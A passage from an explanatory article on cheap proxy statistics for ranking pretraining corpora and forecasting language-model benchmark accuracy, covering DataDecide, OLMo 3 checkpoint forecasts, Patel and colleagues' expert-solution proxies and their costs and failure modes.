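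They report that ranking the corpora by the accuracy of small models needed about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. But accuracy is a weak baseline for models that small. *DataDecide* had already shown that the probability of the correct answer gives good decisions on many tests with 0.01 per cent of the target compute. The researchers also picked the best of their 80 statistics after seeing the correct ranking of the same corpora, so a developer who had to pick one in advance should expect a somewhat lower figure.

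The best statistic changes with the setting. Agreement on common tokens was the best guide to corpora for small base models. But when the researchers fitted three statistics together to the scores of all 18 reasoning models, agreement on common tokens had a negative weight in the best combination. All of the strong models get common tokens right, so once the other two statistics were included, more agreement on those tokens lowered a model's predicted score.

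Their forecasting test used checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they fitted a curve from a predictor to accuracy on checkpoints up to step 80,000, then used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with the statistics, 5.9 with loss on FineWeb and 5.5 with the number of training steps. The difference was larger on HellaSwag, where the errors were 0.3, 9.4 and 10.5 points.

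The averages hide differences between tests. The statistics were the best predictor on five of the ten tests, FineWeb loss on three and training steps on two. On OpenBookQA, the statistics missed by 6.9 points, while the number of steps predicted the score almost exactly. On ARC Easy, the statistics missed by 4.9 points and loss by 0.1. Each test had only one final checkpoint to predict, from one run, so a single accurate prediction may be partly luck.

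### The price of being close to the task

Reading a set of solutions takes little time. Patel and colleagues needed less than five minutes for each evaluation, while generating one set of answers to 100 problems took about two hours. The main difficulty is getting the information the proxies need. Perplexity correlations need benchmark scores for dozens of existing models, and task loss needs questions with known answers. Expert solutions need a person or model that can solve the problems, and the learned combination also needs scores on several similar benchmarks.

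A proxy built from a benchmark can copy that benchmark's mistakes. If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model lowers its task loss by giving the wrong answer high probability. Errors in expert solutions seem to do less harm, at least when the expert is strong. Koh and colleagues saw little improvement when they removed solutions with wrong answers. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem still contains many correct steps. None of these studies tested much weaker experts.

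A model can also score well by resembling the expert. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, 9 of the 18 models were built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts was a Qwen3 model. Related models are likely to phrase their reasoning similarly, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. Averaging over experts from three developers reduces this risk, and repeating the ranking with an unrelated expert could test for it.

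The risk grows when developers use a proxy to search for training data. A corpus full of worked solutions in the expert's style would lower the loss on such solutions, whether or not the model learned to solve new problems. Selecting text by correlation also specialises a model. In Thrush and colleagues' experiments, a model usually did best on a benchmark when its training text had been selected for that benchmark.

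For a task that nobody has measured, a developer has to use a proxy fitted on related tasks, and its accuracy depends heavily on how many there are. When Patel and colleagues fitted their proxies on three benchmarks and half of the models, the learned combination still reached a rho of 0.74 on the other three benchmarks. When they fitted on only one benchmark, rho fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used. The low end of that range is no better than the loss on FineWeb, which can be computed without a benchmark. They did not test long documents, open-ended writing or multi-step agent tasks, and related benchmarks may not exist for those.
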